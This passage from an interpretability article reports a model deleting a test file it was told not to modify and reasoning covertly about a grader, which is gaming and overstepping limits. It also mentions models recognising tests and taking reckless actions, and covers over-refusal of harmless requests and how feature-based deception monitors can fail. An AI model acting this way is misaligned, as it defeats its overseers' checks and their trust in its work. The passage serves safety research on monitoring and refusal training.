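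An audit can also miss a concept because the SAE has no feature for it, and testing more combinations of known features won't fix that. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw it delete a test file it had been told not to modify. A tool that translates activations into text indicated reasoning about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. The SAE showed features for rule-breaking but none for graders, and Anthropic suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned one.

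### Where partial explanations have been enough

An incomplete circuit can still be a good place to intervene. Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the neurons in one refusal circuit and compared this with training an equal number of random neurons. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that received a harmful response, averaged over four training runs.

| Model | Circuit neurons trained | Random neurons trained |
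|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.4% | 12.6% |

Training the circuit also avoided a common side effect, the refusal of harmless requests. In one comparison, Llama refused 1.6% of these requests afterwards, compared with 18.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. For this purpose, the circuit doesn't have to be unique or complete, only better than the alternatives, and it isn't always better. When the researchers trained Qwen on pairs of good and bad responses instead, training random neurons prevented harmful responses equally well and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests (8.0%, compared with 17.6% for the circuit).

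Chu and colleagues strengthened their three groups of refusal components in six models. The average share of safe responses under a standard attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 1.7 percentage points. Strengthening all three groups helped more than strengthening any one. Independent effects would also add up, so this alone isn't evidence of an interaction, though the improvement is useful either way.

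Single directions were also enough in the system cards. Researchers can show that a model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests by finding one direction whose inhibition changes the behaviour more than inhibiting random directions does. But if no single direction has an effect, missed interactions could make it wrong to conclude that the behaviour doesn't depend on such recognition.

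An explanation can meet an even lower standard and still be useful for monitoring. If two features both indicate deception and are active together, ablating either one might change nothing, but a monitor can use either one to detect deception, so redundancy can make monitoring easier. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used SAE features for deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested to monitor samples of the model's transcripts during training. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that internal evidence indicates the model recognises some of its reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while taking them, which is the kind of signal a monitor could use.

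A monitor fails when the behaviour is produced without activating the chosen features, as could happen if a normally idle backup took over. It can also fail because the features are only loosely related to the behaviour. On an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to separate misaligned from acceptable responses using four of the features it had inhibited, individually and by summing their activity. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, the features did only slightly better than chance.
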